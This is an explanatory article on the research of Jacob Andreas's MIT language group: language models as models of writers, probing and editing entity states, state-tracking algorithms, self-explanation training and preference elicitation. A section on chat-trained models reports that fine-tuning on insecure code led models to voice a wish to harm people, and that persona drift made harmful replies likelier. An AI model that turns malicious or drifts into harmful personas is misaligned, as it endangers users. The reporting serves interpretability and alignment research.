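# Jacob Andreas's Language and Intelligence Group at MIT and Its Safety-Relevant Research

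## The group and its account of language models as models of writers

The Language and Intelligence Group ("Lingo") at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies how machines learn and use human language. It is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Jacob Andreas, who leads the group, joined MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS) in 2019 and received tenure in July 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*.

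According to MIT CSAIL's profile page *Jacob Andreas*, the group's goal is software that everyone can use in the languages they already speak. The group does not present itself as a safety group. In MIT's *Advising statement*, a note to prospective students, Andreas lists its current interests as how language models work, how to move knowledge and goals from people's heads into automated systems (or the reverse), and how to train models to identify gaps in their knowledge. In Zewe's (2026) *Learning the language of machine learning*, he says he would like to train models "to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate".

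The group's publication list at MIT CSAIL covers topics as varied as sperm whale vocalizations and the board game Diplomacy. The papers most relevant to safety are about what language models represent about writers and the world, how a model can question people about their preferences, and how to make a model's answers consistent with one another. The list also includes two 2024 works: MAIA, an automated interpretability agent, and *Unforgettable generalization in language models*, a study of unlearning.

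### Looking inside a language model

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives every possible next token a probability. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

A language model converts text into probabilities by computing a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, for each token at each layer. No designer decides what these numbers stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To test whether hidden representations encode that a product review is favorable, a researcher collects them from many reviews,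 fits the weights on some of the reviews using their star ratings, and checks the probe on the rest.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the hidden representation, for example by moving it toward the average for unfavorable reviews, and observe whether the output also becomes unfavorable.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

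Language models learn from text alone. The people who wrote the text had beliefs and purposes, but the training data contain no direct record of either. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument from this fact in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system that sees only the words learns form but not meaning.

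*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a narrower claim than "language models understand". Andreas asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to continue a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, and the model's account of what Pat expects changed with Pat's background. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is wrong.

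Andreas put the idea as two claims:

- **C1:** while predicting the next word, current language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who wrote the text, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- **C2:** these representations causally shape the model's predictions, and so stand to the generated text as a writer's state of mind stands to what the writer says.

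Andreas calls a system that satisfies both conditions an agent model. It predicts how an agent's observations, beliefs and goals relate to what the agent says or does. He does not claim that such a system is like a human in general. If it has beliefs and goals, it has them in the sense that a robot's mapping and planning software does.

Andreas describes what can be inferred about a writer using the belief-desire-intention model, which he borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief *B* is a probability distribution over possible states of the world. A desire *D* is a ranking or weighting of possible future states. An agent forms intentions about how to act from its beliefs and desires. Some of these are communicative intentions, which are what the writer wants to convey to achieve a goal. A body of text is then produced in three sampling steps.

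1. Draw an agent with beliefs and desires from the population: (*B*, *D*) ~ p_agent.
2. Draw a communicative intention that fits them: *I* ~ p_intention(· | *B*, *D*).
3. Draw an utterance that carries out the intention: *U* ~ p_utterance(· | *I*).

The training data contain only the utterances (*U*), not the beliefs (*B*), desires (*D*) and intentions (*I*) behind them. A language model therefore learns a smoothed version of p(*U*), the distribution obtained by summing over every combination of *B*, *D* and *I* that could have produced the text. But the text does reflect these hidden variables. Suppose a text starts to explain the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some information about what else such a writer believes. Andreas expects models to learn to represent *B*, *D* and *I* just as they learn to represent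 grammar, which is also unlabeled in the training data, because doing so makes the next word easier to predict.

The scheme is a simplification. Andreas notes that people also write out of emotion or with no particular message in mind, and that programs generate some of the text on the web.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas demonstrated the idea in a miniature world with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The three types contribute equally to an encyclopedia. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions drawn from that author's beliefs, and nothing in the article identifies the author.

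He generated 10,000 such articles and trained an LSTM on them, an older kind of neural network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a single hidden state, here 512 numbers. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the articles that the trained model generated were mostly consistent with a single author's beliefs: 31% fit an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the training mix. The evidence for C1 is that a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token recovered the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. To test C2, Andreas set the model's initial hidden state to the average over A-type articles, and the model then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

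A short calculation, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Andreas's paper, shows why prediction rewards guessing the author. Let the two belief sets have *n* propositions each and none in common, and let the three author types be equally likely at the start. An A-type author produces any given proposition from set A with probability 1/*n*, an O-type author with probability 1/(2*n*), and a B-type author never. After *k* propositions, all from set A, Bayes' rule gives

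P(A-type author) = (1/*n*)ᵏ / [(1/*n*)ᵏ + (1/2*n*)ᵏ] = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ).

That probability is 2/3 after one proposition and 32/33 after five. A model that tracks the author can then assign odds of 65 to 1 that the next proposition also comes from set A, compared with even odds for a model that ignores the earlier text.

The same assumptions limit the probe's accuracy. One time in sixteen, an O-type author's first five propositions all come from a single set, and the best available guess about the author is then wrong. If each proposition counts as one token, no prediction based on only the first five could exceed 47/48, or 98%, accuracy. The LSTM's hidden state apparently contained nearly all the information the text provided about its author.

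The experiment partly answers Bender and Koller. Andreas shows that text carries indirect evidence about its writers, because most documents are coherent even when the collection is not, and that an ordinary prediction objective is enough to extract some of that evidence. He concedes that the LSTM as a whole has no communicative intent. But an A-type "belief" in the experiment is only a cluster of strings that tend to appear together, and the LSTM learned which strings go together but nothing about cats or elephants. Someone who holds that meaning requires contact with the world can therefore accept all the results without changing their view. Andreas allows that a purely syntactic model might one day explain the results from real systems as well.

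Andreas argues in a footnote to the paper that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. Beliefs exist only for the particular agents it is modeling in a given context. On this view, the question "does the model believe that vaccines are safe?" is incomplete without a context, and hence a writer.

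### Evidence from models up to 2022

For real models, Andreas relied on published experiments by other researchers and one from his own group, the 2021 work on entity states (the current properties of things a text describes). These experiments date from the GPT-3 era or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Andreas's example for intentions is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. Like the encyclopedia's articles, the reviews contradict one another, but each is mostly consistent with itself. Radford's team found a single number in the model's hidden state that predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they fixed it at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews accordingly. This is good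 evidence for both claims, though for a very simple intention.

Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues then changed the supposed writer. Truthfulness rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to answer truthfully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained facts relevant to the questions, so some of the knowledge must already have been in the model. The result is consistent with C1 and C2 but doesn't test the mechanism, because nobody probed or altered a hidden representation and the professor prompt stated the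 desired behavior outright.

Andreas acknowledges the models' failures. Even when answering as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. GPT-3 could also contradict itself, writing in the voice of a single narrator that she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died and that her mother always made it for her as a child. Other researchers had found that models lose track of what a text has introduced when it contains negation or distracting material. Andreas attributes such errors partly to training data that lacks information about authors, which models must then infer on their own. He also blames context windows, which were then limited to a few thousand tokens, and networks that do a fixed amount of computation per token, when planning may need an open-ended search. Those last two limits have since loosened considerably, as models can now process far longer texts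 and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Why a model might track truth

If writers differ in how truthful they are, a model that infers its writer should also infer something about the truth of what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a testable account of why linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many models. The account assumes that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked each reported event as certain or not, about 2% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

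They then built a toy world modeled on the encyclopedia. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it uses the first pair to infer whether the example is true or random. With very many possible attributes, the gain equals the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

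Although that gain is small, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) achieved it even at 99%. The model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. A linear separation between true and false examples appeared only after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model stopped predicting the correct attribute in false contexts. The model compares the attribute it has memorized with the one it has just read. When the two match, they largely cancel in the hidden representation, and the network's normalization step turns the smaller remainder into a more confident prediction.

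Ravfogel and colleagues found related behavior in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. When a factual sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the hidden representations along the true–false direction tended to raise that probability, even after false context.

This fits Andreas's footnote. In this account, the "truth direction" is an estimate of how reliable the current document is, not a belief held by the whole model. One weakness of the toy world is that "true" there means whatever attribute is most frequent in training, whereas on TruthfulQA the most frequent answer is wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several possibilities and do not expect it to operate unchanged in full-size models.

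### After chat training

People now mostly use models that developers have trained further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example dialogues. In later stages, it is trained toward answers that people, other models or automatic checks score highly. This post-training favors one writer, the assistant, over all others. Research from 2026 suggests that C1 still holds fairly well for these models, because they use the same internal material for the assistant as for other characters, though the description of a model as neutral among possible writers holds less well.

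In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue for this account and credit Andreas, among others, with the idea. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters before post-training, which then selects and refines one of them. Their best evidence is that models trained to write insecure code, with no other change, began to express a wish to harm people. That makes sense if training shifts a model toward the kind of writer who would have produced the training text, since someone who slips security holes into a client's program is probably malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same outputs no longer implied malice, and the broader misbehavior did not appear.

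Work on hidden representations gives similar evidence. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and compared the average hidden representations. In each model, these varied most along an axis from theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to assistant-like ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was near the assistant-like end. They found nearly the same axes in Google's Gemma 2 before post-training, although they checked only that one model and had it read text written by the chat version. Emotional conversations, or questions about the model's own nature, moved the hidden representations away from the assistant end, and harmful or bizarre replies became more likely.

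*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this account by fine-tuning an assistant on stories about human characters, after which the assistant can take on those characters' traits. If an assistant is a blend of other people's voices, it may also inherit their values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises this as a problem for alignment, since those values may include some that the developers never intended.

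A coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model is a neutral simulator of writers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model was typically near even odds across many variants of the test. If the model only simulated writers, the assistant's preferences should not affect how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over when the model writes as someone else, and they leave open whether the persona account is complete.

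In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, while five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own text. Llama 3.1 before post-training did not show this pattern. Andreas had written in 2022 that a model starts without commitment to any set of beliefs and acquires one as it samples each word. But when asked to "think of a food", the post-trained Llama settled on the same few answers far more often than the original did, and its uncertainty rose when the researchers forced an opening about a different food. These were older open models on simple prompts, and it is unknown how far the effect extends to agents that read large amounts of other people's text.

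C2 needs a different kind of qualification. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Linear probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Simple word statistics also separated the classes well, so the probes may not have found anything deep about the author. On average, post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training however corrected answers that several of the original models had got wrong, even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly.

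Laubrock's findings are compatible with Andreas's C2, which is about how an inferred writer shapes the text a model then produces, because Laubrock's models were answering a direct question about the writer. The findings do mean that asking a model about an author is a poor way to learn what it represents about that author. Fine-tuning also changes the answers easily. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled examples from news texts to the fine-tuning data, the models' judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages.

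## How models represent the world a text describes

A text also carries information about the situation it describes, much of it unstated. After someone drains a beaker, the beaker is empty, whether or not a sentence mentions it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models encode the states of entities like the beaker. Their framework comes from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to the set of situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition such as "the chest is empty" is true if it holds in all of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some.

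### Reading the state of a beaker

Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the colored liquids in a row of beakers and then give human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a program that generates text adventures in which a player moves between rooms, opens containers and picks up objects. An Alchemy text always contains enough information to work out what each beaker holds, while in TextWorld some facts stay unknown because the player has not explored everything.

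The models were BART and T5, both small and from around 2019. In each, an encoder turns the input text into hidden representations, and a decoder generates a continuation from them. The researchers fine-tuned the models to continue the two kinds of text, without labels for the states. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its output. For a beaker, the probe works in three steps.

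1. Average the hidden representations of the words that introduce the beaker at the start of the text, such as "the third beaker has 4 blue". Call the result *h*.
2. Write each possible final content as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", and encode it with the same model to get a vector *e*.
3. Choose the content with the highest score *e* · (*Wh* + *b*). The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are all that the probe learns.

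The words in step 1 describe the initial contents, but the probe has to recover the final contents. This is possible because the encoder processes the text in both directions, so the representation of an early word can reflect later instructions.

The table compares the probe with three controls. One predicts that nothing changes, one always predicts the most frequent final state, and one applies the same probe to a network with random weights. An entity counts as correct only if the probe gets all of that entity's properties right, and a whole state counts as correct only if every entity is correct.

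| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Nothing changes | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most frequent state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |

Most of the advantage came from pretraining on general text. T5 scored 74.1% on beakers without any fine-tuning, while the best model fine-tuned without pretraining scored 62.8%.

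A score of 75% on beakers is less impressive next to the 63% for assuming that nothing changes. BART's error rate was 45% on beakers whose contents had changed and 13% on the rest. The probe therefore got more than half of the changed beakers right, where the "nothing changes" rule is always wrong, but its mistakes were heavily skewed toward "empty". Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later argued that the task was too easy, because a rule that only tracks which beakers someone has emptied achieves most of the probe's accuracy. In his lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) accepted much of this criticism, though he said that none of the purely word-based rules his group had tried quite matched the probe. He also thought that the representations probably amount to a record of the statements about each object in the text and what follows from them.

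Information about an object's state sits mostly where the text mentions the object. In Andreas's slides on the 2021 paper, a probe of BART on Alchemy is right 39% of the time when it reads only the word "the" at the start of a beaker's description, and 74% when it reads only the color word. On the next beaker's color word, accuracy drops to about 35%, little better than guessing the most frequent state. The pattern was much weaker in TextWorld, where Li and colleagues could read the state of a chest from mentions of another object, such as a key, with a loss of only one to three percentage points.

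### Emptying a beaker by hand

To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose two texts begin with the same three beakers, holding 2 units of green, 2 of red and 1 of green. One text ends with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the other with an instruction to drain the second.

1. Encode the first text. Its second beaker still holds 2 red.
2. Encode the second text. Its second beaker ends up empty.
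3. In the first encoding, replace the hidden representations of the words that introduce the second beaker with those from the second encoding. The words are identical in both texts, so only the numbers change.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

The combined encoding did not come from any input text, but if the decoder relies on entity states, it should treat the first and second beakers as empty. It could then sensibly continue with "Mix the third beaker", but not with "Mix the first beaker" or "Mix the second beaker". With T5, 75% of the generated instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited encodings. With BART, 58% were possible, compared with 20% and 16%.

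The probe alone could not rule out that the decoder wrote plausible instructions from word patterns. The edit does rule this out, at least in part, because the output changed while the words stayed the same. The probe supports a claim like Andreas's C1, and the edit supports one like his C2.

The edit swapped entire representations, so the decoder may rely on something in them other than what the probe reads. Li and colleagues also note that they did not establish whether a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in its representation of the state. They tested the edit on a model fine-tuned on Alchemy texts built from templates, which made the output easy to check.

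### Editing facts

*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) turned this kind of edit into a general tool called REMEDI. It takes a fact in plain words, such as "plays the oboe", and adds a vector computed from it to the hidden representation of an entity: *z* = *h*_entity + *W* *h*_attribute + *b*. Hernandez and colleagues trained *W* and *b* on the model's output so that, if John was edited to play the oboe, the model would write that he goes to work at the concert hall. They tested REMEDI mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Given one sentence from a person's biography, GPT-J picked the right occupation out of 28 in 55% of cases without the edit and 71% with it. When the new fact contradicted what the model had learned in training, the model favored the new fact 98.2% of the time after an edit, against 80.2% when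 the prompt simply stated it. Text about other entities did not change, but the edited entity lost some of its other traits. After an edit that made Leonhard Euler work in opera, the model wrote that he was born in Venice. The same vectors predicted poorly when the unedited model would ignore its prompt, with a correlation of 0.24 between predicted and actual failures, against 0.93 for a classifier trained on labeled failures.

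Such edits change one representation without updating related ones. In the 2024 lecture, Andreas described moving Sundar Pichai from Google to Apple by editing the representation of Pichai's name. The model would still answer "Pichai" when asked who runs Google, because its representation of Google hasn't changed. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map as it was. He suggests grading world models by the questions they can answer without much outside work. For example, a map of the solar system gives distances, while an orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can also predict the next eclipse. A full physical simulation can also work out what would happen if two planets swapped places. He placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between the map and the orrery. He added a question mark to the title of the talk's 2025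 version, and in its abstract he treats part of the debate as a matter of terminology.

### How a model tracks a series of changes

The beaker study found states in a model but did not explain how the model computes them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this computation in a minimal version of the problem in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* The model reads a list of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. With five or more objects, any problem in the complexity class NC¹, which includes evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into this task.

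As a small example, start with the order ABC and swap the objects in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again:

ABC → BAC → BCA → ACB → CAB

A person would apply the rearrangements one at a time, from left to right. A transformer that did the same, using one layer per rearrangement, would need 100 layers for 100 rearrangements, but Pythia-160M, the main model in the study, has 12. Li and colleagues found no sign of this method, and their trained models used one of two other methods.

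The **associative algorithm** combines the rearrangements in groups. Swaps one and two together move the front object to the back (ABC → BCA), and so do swaps three and four (BCA → CAB). Doing this move twice turns ABC into CAB, the right answer. A transformer can combine all neighboring pairs in one layer and combine the results in the next, so the number of rearrangements in each group doubles with each layer, and seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. Along the way, the model stores the effect each group would have on any starting order, and the actual order appears only at the end.

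The **parity-associative algorithm** first finds the order's parity, meaning whether it is even or odd. Every swap changes the parity, so after four swaps the order must be even. Of the six possible orders of three objects, only ABC, BCA and CAB are even. Finding the parity requires only counting, which a transformer can do in a few early layers. A procedure like the associative one then picks out CAB from those three even orders.

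Li and colleagues used interventions and probes to tell the two apart. They ran a model on a list whose first rearrangement they had changed, copied in hidden representations from the original list up to a certain position, and checked how far this restored the original answer. In every model, the opening stretch that no longer mattered grew longer in deeper layers, as grouping predicts. In some models, copying in a middle region restored part of the answer but not its parity. In those models, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers. With three objects, a probe for the full order gave the right answer a probability of about one third from roughly the second layer on, as expected when three candidates remain. In the other models, the parity was readable only at the last layer or not at all. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either algorithm must show that algorithm's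 patterns, but that showing them does not prove the model carries it out exactly.

Models of both types were almost perfect on lists of up to about 100 rearrangements, the length used in training, so a test at those lengths would not have revealed which type a model was. Beyond that, the parity-associative models still got the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists, then began to get both the parity and the order wrong at the same point.

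Which algorithm a model learns depends mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and very little on its size. GPT-2 models learned each one about equally often. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Sometimes reordering the training examples changed which one a model learned. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward either algorithm by training them on another task first. Models that first learned to predict parity ended up with the parity-associative algorithm, while randomly initialized models that first learned to predict the next symbol in documents with a simple topic structure always ended up with the associative one.

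Nobody has shown that models use either algorithm when they read about beakers or people, and Li and colleagues call this the most important open question. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking problems more finely than earlier work. It ranks them by algebraic structure, from facts that never change once written, to values that a later step can overwrite, to systems whose parts interact without restriction.

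### Training a model to explain itself

In all of this work, people inspect the model from outside. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn to explain its internal computations in words. The team, from MIT and the research lab Transluce, hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They called this the privileged access hypothesis. The explainer is the model that produces the explanations, and the target is the model being explained. In self-explanation, the explainer starts as a copy of the target, and training changes only the copy.

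Existing interpretability methods supplied the training answers for three types of question.

- **What does a feature respond to?** A feature here is a direction in the hidden representations, found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into many directions of which only a few are active at once. The reference answers are descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database, where language models had written them from examples of text that activates each feature. The explainer receives the feature as if it were a word in its prompt.
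- **What changes when an activation is replaced?** While the target processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace part of its hidden representation with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
- **Which input words matter?** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

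For the first type, the main target was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives scores out of 100. For features that the explainer had not seen in training, a language model judged how close the explainer's description was to the reference. Full activations, meaning entire hidden representations, have no reference descriptions, so their score measures how well the explainer's description predicts where in a text the activation is strong.

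| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbor method copies the description of the most similar training feature, and the untrained method prompts the original model to explain what the inserted vector means. Training clearly helps. Greater size doesn't make up for being a different model, since the 70B model did worse than the 8B target on both measures. On full activations, the 70B model and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did worse than even the untrained target. Self-explanation also needed little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached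 only 35% of its own.

Llama-3-8B, however, did about as well as the target. It is an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, and its hidden representations are 97% similar to the target's, compared with 21% for the 70B model and almost zero for Qwen3-8B. Explainers with more similar representations generally scored higher. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a shared format that any closely related model can read, rather than from a model's special access to itself. The results for a second target, Google's Gemma-2-9B, go against the literal hypothesis. It scored 43 on its own features, while its chat-trained version scored 57 on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the general skills that chat training adds.

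The other two types of question produced clearer gaps in the percentage of explanations that were exactly right. On replaced activations, Qwen3-8B scored 64.0% when explaining itself, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1% when explaining Qwen, and Qwen without training scored 5.0%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. On removed hints, Qwen scored 83.4% on itself and Llama 58.1% on Qwen; Llama scored 63.8% on itself and Qwen 56.7% on Llama. Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot account for the results. But the comparison involved only two unrelated models. Without a closely related model such as Llama-3-8B, it can't show whether the advantage comes from a model's access to its own internals or from the similarity between explainer and target.

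It is also unclear how much the explanations draw on the model's internals. When the researchers withheld the replaced activation from the Qwen explainer, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's score with the activation. A copy of Qwen can score well by working out what Qwen would say. This also applies to hints, because the correct explanation depends on the target's answer to the question without the hint. Training still made a practical difference on the hint task. Before training, Qwen predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them.

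The training answers come from imperfect methods. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27% of them to plain explainer errors. In about 44%, the reference description was wrong or vague. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts, but the reference description was that it marked technical terms about computation. Random errors like this one may average out in training, but if an interpretability method is systematically wrong, an explainer trained on its outputs will learn the same error and score well for repeating it. Li and colleagues advise checking a model's self-explanations against direct experiments on its internals when the stakes are high.

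## How a model can find out what a person wants

A language model can infer some of a writer's goals from text, but a user's request often contains too little information to show what they want. Someone who asks for tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve. Examples leave similar gaps, since a few articles the user liked don't show whether they would also like tennis satire. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model fill these gaps by asking the user questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

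Questions take up the user's time, so a good method has to get accurate information cheaply. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to maximize:

α · (alignment between user and model) − β · (cost to the user)

More formally, let *f* be the user's own judgment of any input, for instance whether they would read a given article. The user provides a specification *s*, which can be a prompt, a set of labeled examples or a conversation, and a model *f̂*(*s*) predicts the user's judgments from it. The goal is then to minimize the average, over users and their specifications, of

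α · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)) + β · *C*(*s*)

Here *A* is the distance between the user's judgments and the model's predictions, and *C* is the user's effort, measured for example by the number of words typed. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Li and colleagues gave every method five minutes with a person and compared how well the resulting models predicted that person's judgments, rather than optimizing the formula directly.

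### From prompts to questions

Methods for specifying a task differ in whether the user gives examples or free text, and in whether the questions depend on earlier answers.

| | Labeled examples | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning | Prompting |
| Interactive | Active learning | GATE |

In supervised learning, the user labels a set of examples, such as articles they would or would not read. In active learning, a program picks the examples from a fixed pool, each time looking for the one whose label would be most informative. In prompting, the user describes the task in writing and has to think of everything relevant without help. In GATE, the user also writes free text, but a model steers the conversation.

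1. The model receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, with an instruction to write the most informative question it can that is still easy to answer.
2. The user answers in as much detail as they like, and the model writes the next question. This continues for five minutes.
3. A model receives the transcript and a new case, such as an article the user has not seen, and estimates the probability that the user would say yes to it.

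Li and colleagues tried three types of question.

- Invented examples, which the user labels. The model might make up an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine" and ask whether the user would be interested in it.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Open-ended questions, for example about what the user does in their free time and why they like it.

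In early trials they also let users chat freely with the model, but it tended to repeat itself or lose track of the task, so they limited each conversation to one type of question.

### Articles, stolen bread and email addresses

Li and colleagues preregistered their experiment and recruited 388 participants, 19 to 31 for each combination of method and task. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 generated the questions and the predictions. Afterwards, each participant judged every test case for their task: 16 magazine and newspaper articles they might want to read, 28 scenarios in which someone steals a loaf of bread, or 54 strings that might be valid email addresses. In every task, one group wrote a prompt instead of answering questions. In the article task, two other groups labeled real examples, which a program chose at random for one group and by active learning for the other.

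The basic score, p(correct), is the probability the model assigns to the user's actual answer. If the model puts the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when the user says no. Li and colleagues preferred this to counting right answers because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer for the whole test set when asked for a plain yes or no.

To reward methods that learn quickly, they measured how much p(correct) had improved after each minute and took the area under that curve. Suppose two methods both end up 0.10 above their starting point after five minutes. The area is 0.25 for a method that climbs steadily the whole time and 0.45 for one that gets there within the first minute and stays there.

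On this measure, open-ended questions significantly outperformed the baselines for articles and email addresses, but only matched written prompts on the bread scenarios. In the first version of the same paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that GATE questions of any type improved on written prompts in 7 of 10 comparisons by area under the curve and in 6 of 10 by p(correct) alone. GATE was still generally ahead at the end of the five minutes, but the difference was not always significant, so much of its advantage is speed. The groups had about 30 people or fewer, so the experiment could have missed real differences. All the participants were English speakers in the United States.

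For email addresses, written prompts did slightly worse than no information. This may be noise, but some participants described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overestimated how much their prompts covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread scenarios, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

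Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. The questions also raised issues they had not considered, more so in the tasks about bread and email addresses than in the one about articles.

A model that raises new issues could also change what people want. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared participants who had talked to GPT-4 with those who had only written a prompt, and found no systematic difference in the share who said yes to each test case. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but not individual changes that cancel out in the group averages.

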